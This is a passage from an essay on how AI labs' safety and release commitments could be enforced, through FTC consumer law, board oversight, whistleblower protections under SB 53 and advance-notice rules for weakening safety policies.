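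Consumer law could apply to a lab that advertises a release condition and secretly ignores it, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive their customers. The FTC has been investigating Anthropic and OpenAI, and Axios reported in October that the agency had demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. The FTC has not publicly accused either company of breaking a release condition.

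This kind of enforcement deters companies from evading a promise but not from openly dropping it, since a company that announces the change is no longer deceiving anyone. It may also lead labs to publish vaguer promises. The government can also enforce selectively. The administration that oversees the inquiry had already punished Anthropic for refusing a contract term, so the company's rivals may wonder whether they face more legal risk from keeping a promise or from displeasing the president.

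### Rules inside the company

A board can veto a release only if it knows about it beforehand. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, said the board learned of ChatGPT's launch in 2022 from Twitter. Around the same time, Microsoft tested a version of Bing containing GPT-4 in India without first getting approval from its joint safety board with OpenAI. Microsoft denied this when the *New York Times* asked in 2024, then confirmed it.

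Directors also need enough support to use their power and stay on the board. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Within days nearly all of the company's staff had threatened to leave, many of them for Microsoft, and the board reinstated him. Future directors could see from this how hard it would be to overrule a popular chief executive, although the dispute was not about a particular release. Vetoing the release of one model is a smaller step than dismissing the chief executive, and might be easier to sustain.

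Employees often know about a breach before the board does. Duball cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI staff raised concerns about security months before the Hugging Face break-in, while executives were asking for faster testing. Until 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements threatened departing employees with the loss of their shares if they criticised the company. OpenAI dropped the threat after journalists exposed it. SB 53 now protects some employees who report serious dangers and requires large labs to give them an anonymous channel for doing so. But the protection covers only staff whose job is to assess or manage such risks, so an engineer on another team who notices a rigged test has less protection. Legislators also removed contractors from the bill.

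Advance notice would give employees, customers and officials time to object before a lab weakens its bar. SB 53 requires a lab to announce a change only after making it. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its security standard eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4. Under a rule requiring 90 days' notice, it would have had to meet the old standard, delay the release until August, or openly breach its policy.

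A notice period can also encourage a lab to drop its condition early, just as the landmine treaty's exit rule may have encouraged countries to withdraw early. A lab that expects next year's model to have trouble meeting the rule could announce a weaker one now, when fewer people are paying attention. A lab could avoid this by applying any looser rule only to models it had not begun to train when it announced the change. But if the old rule was a mistake, the lab would still have to follow it for at least one more model.
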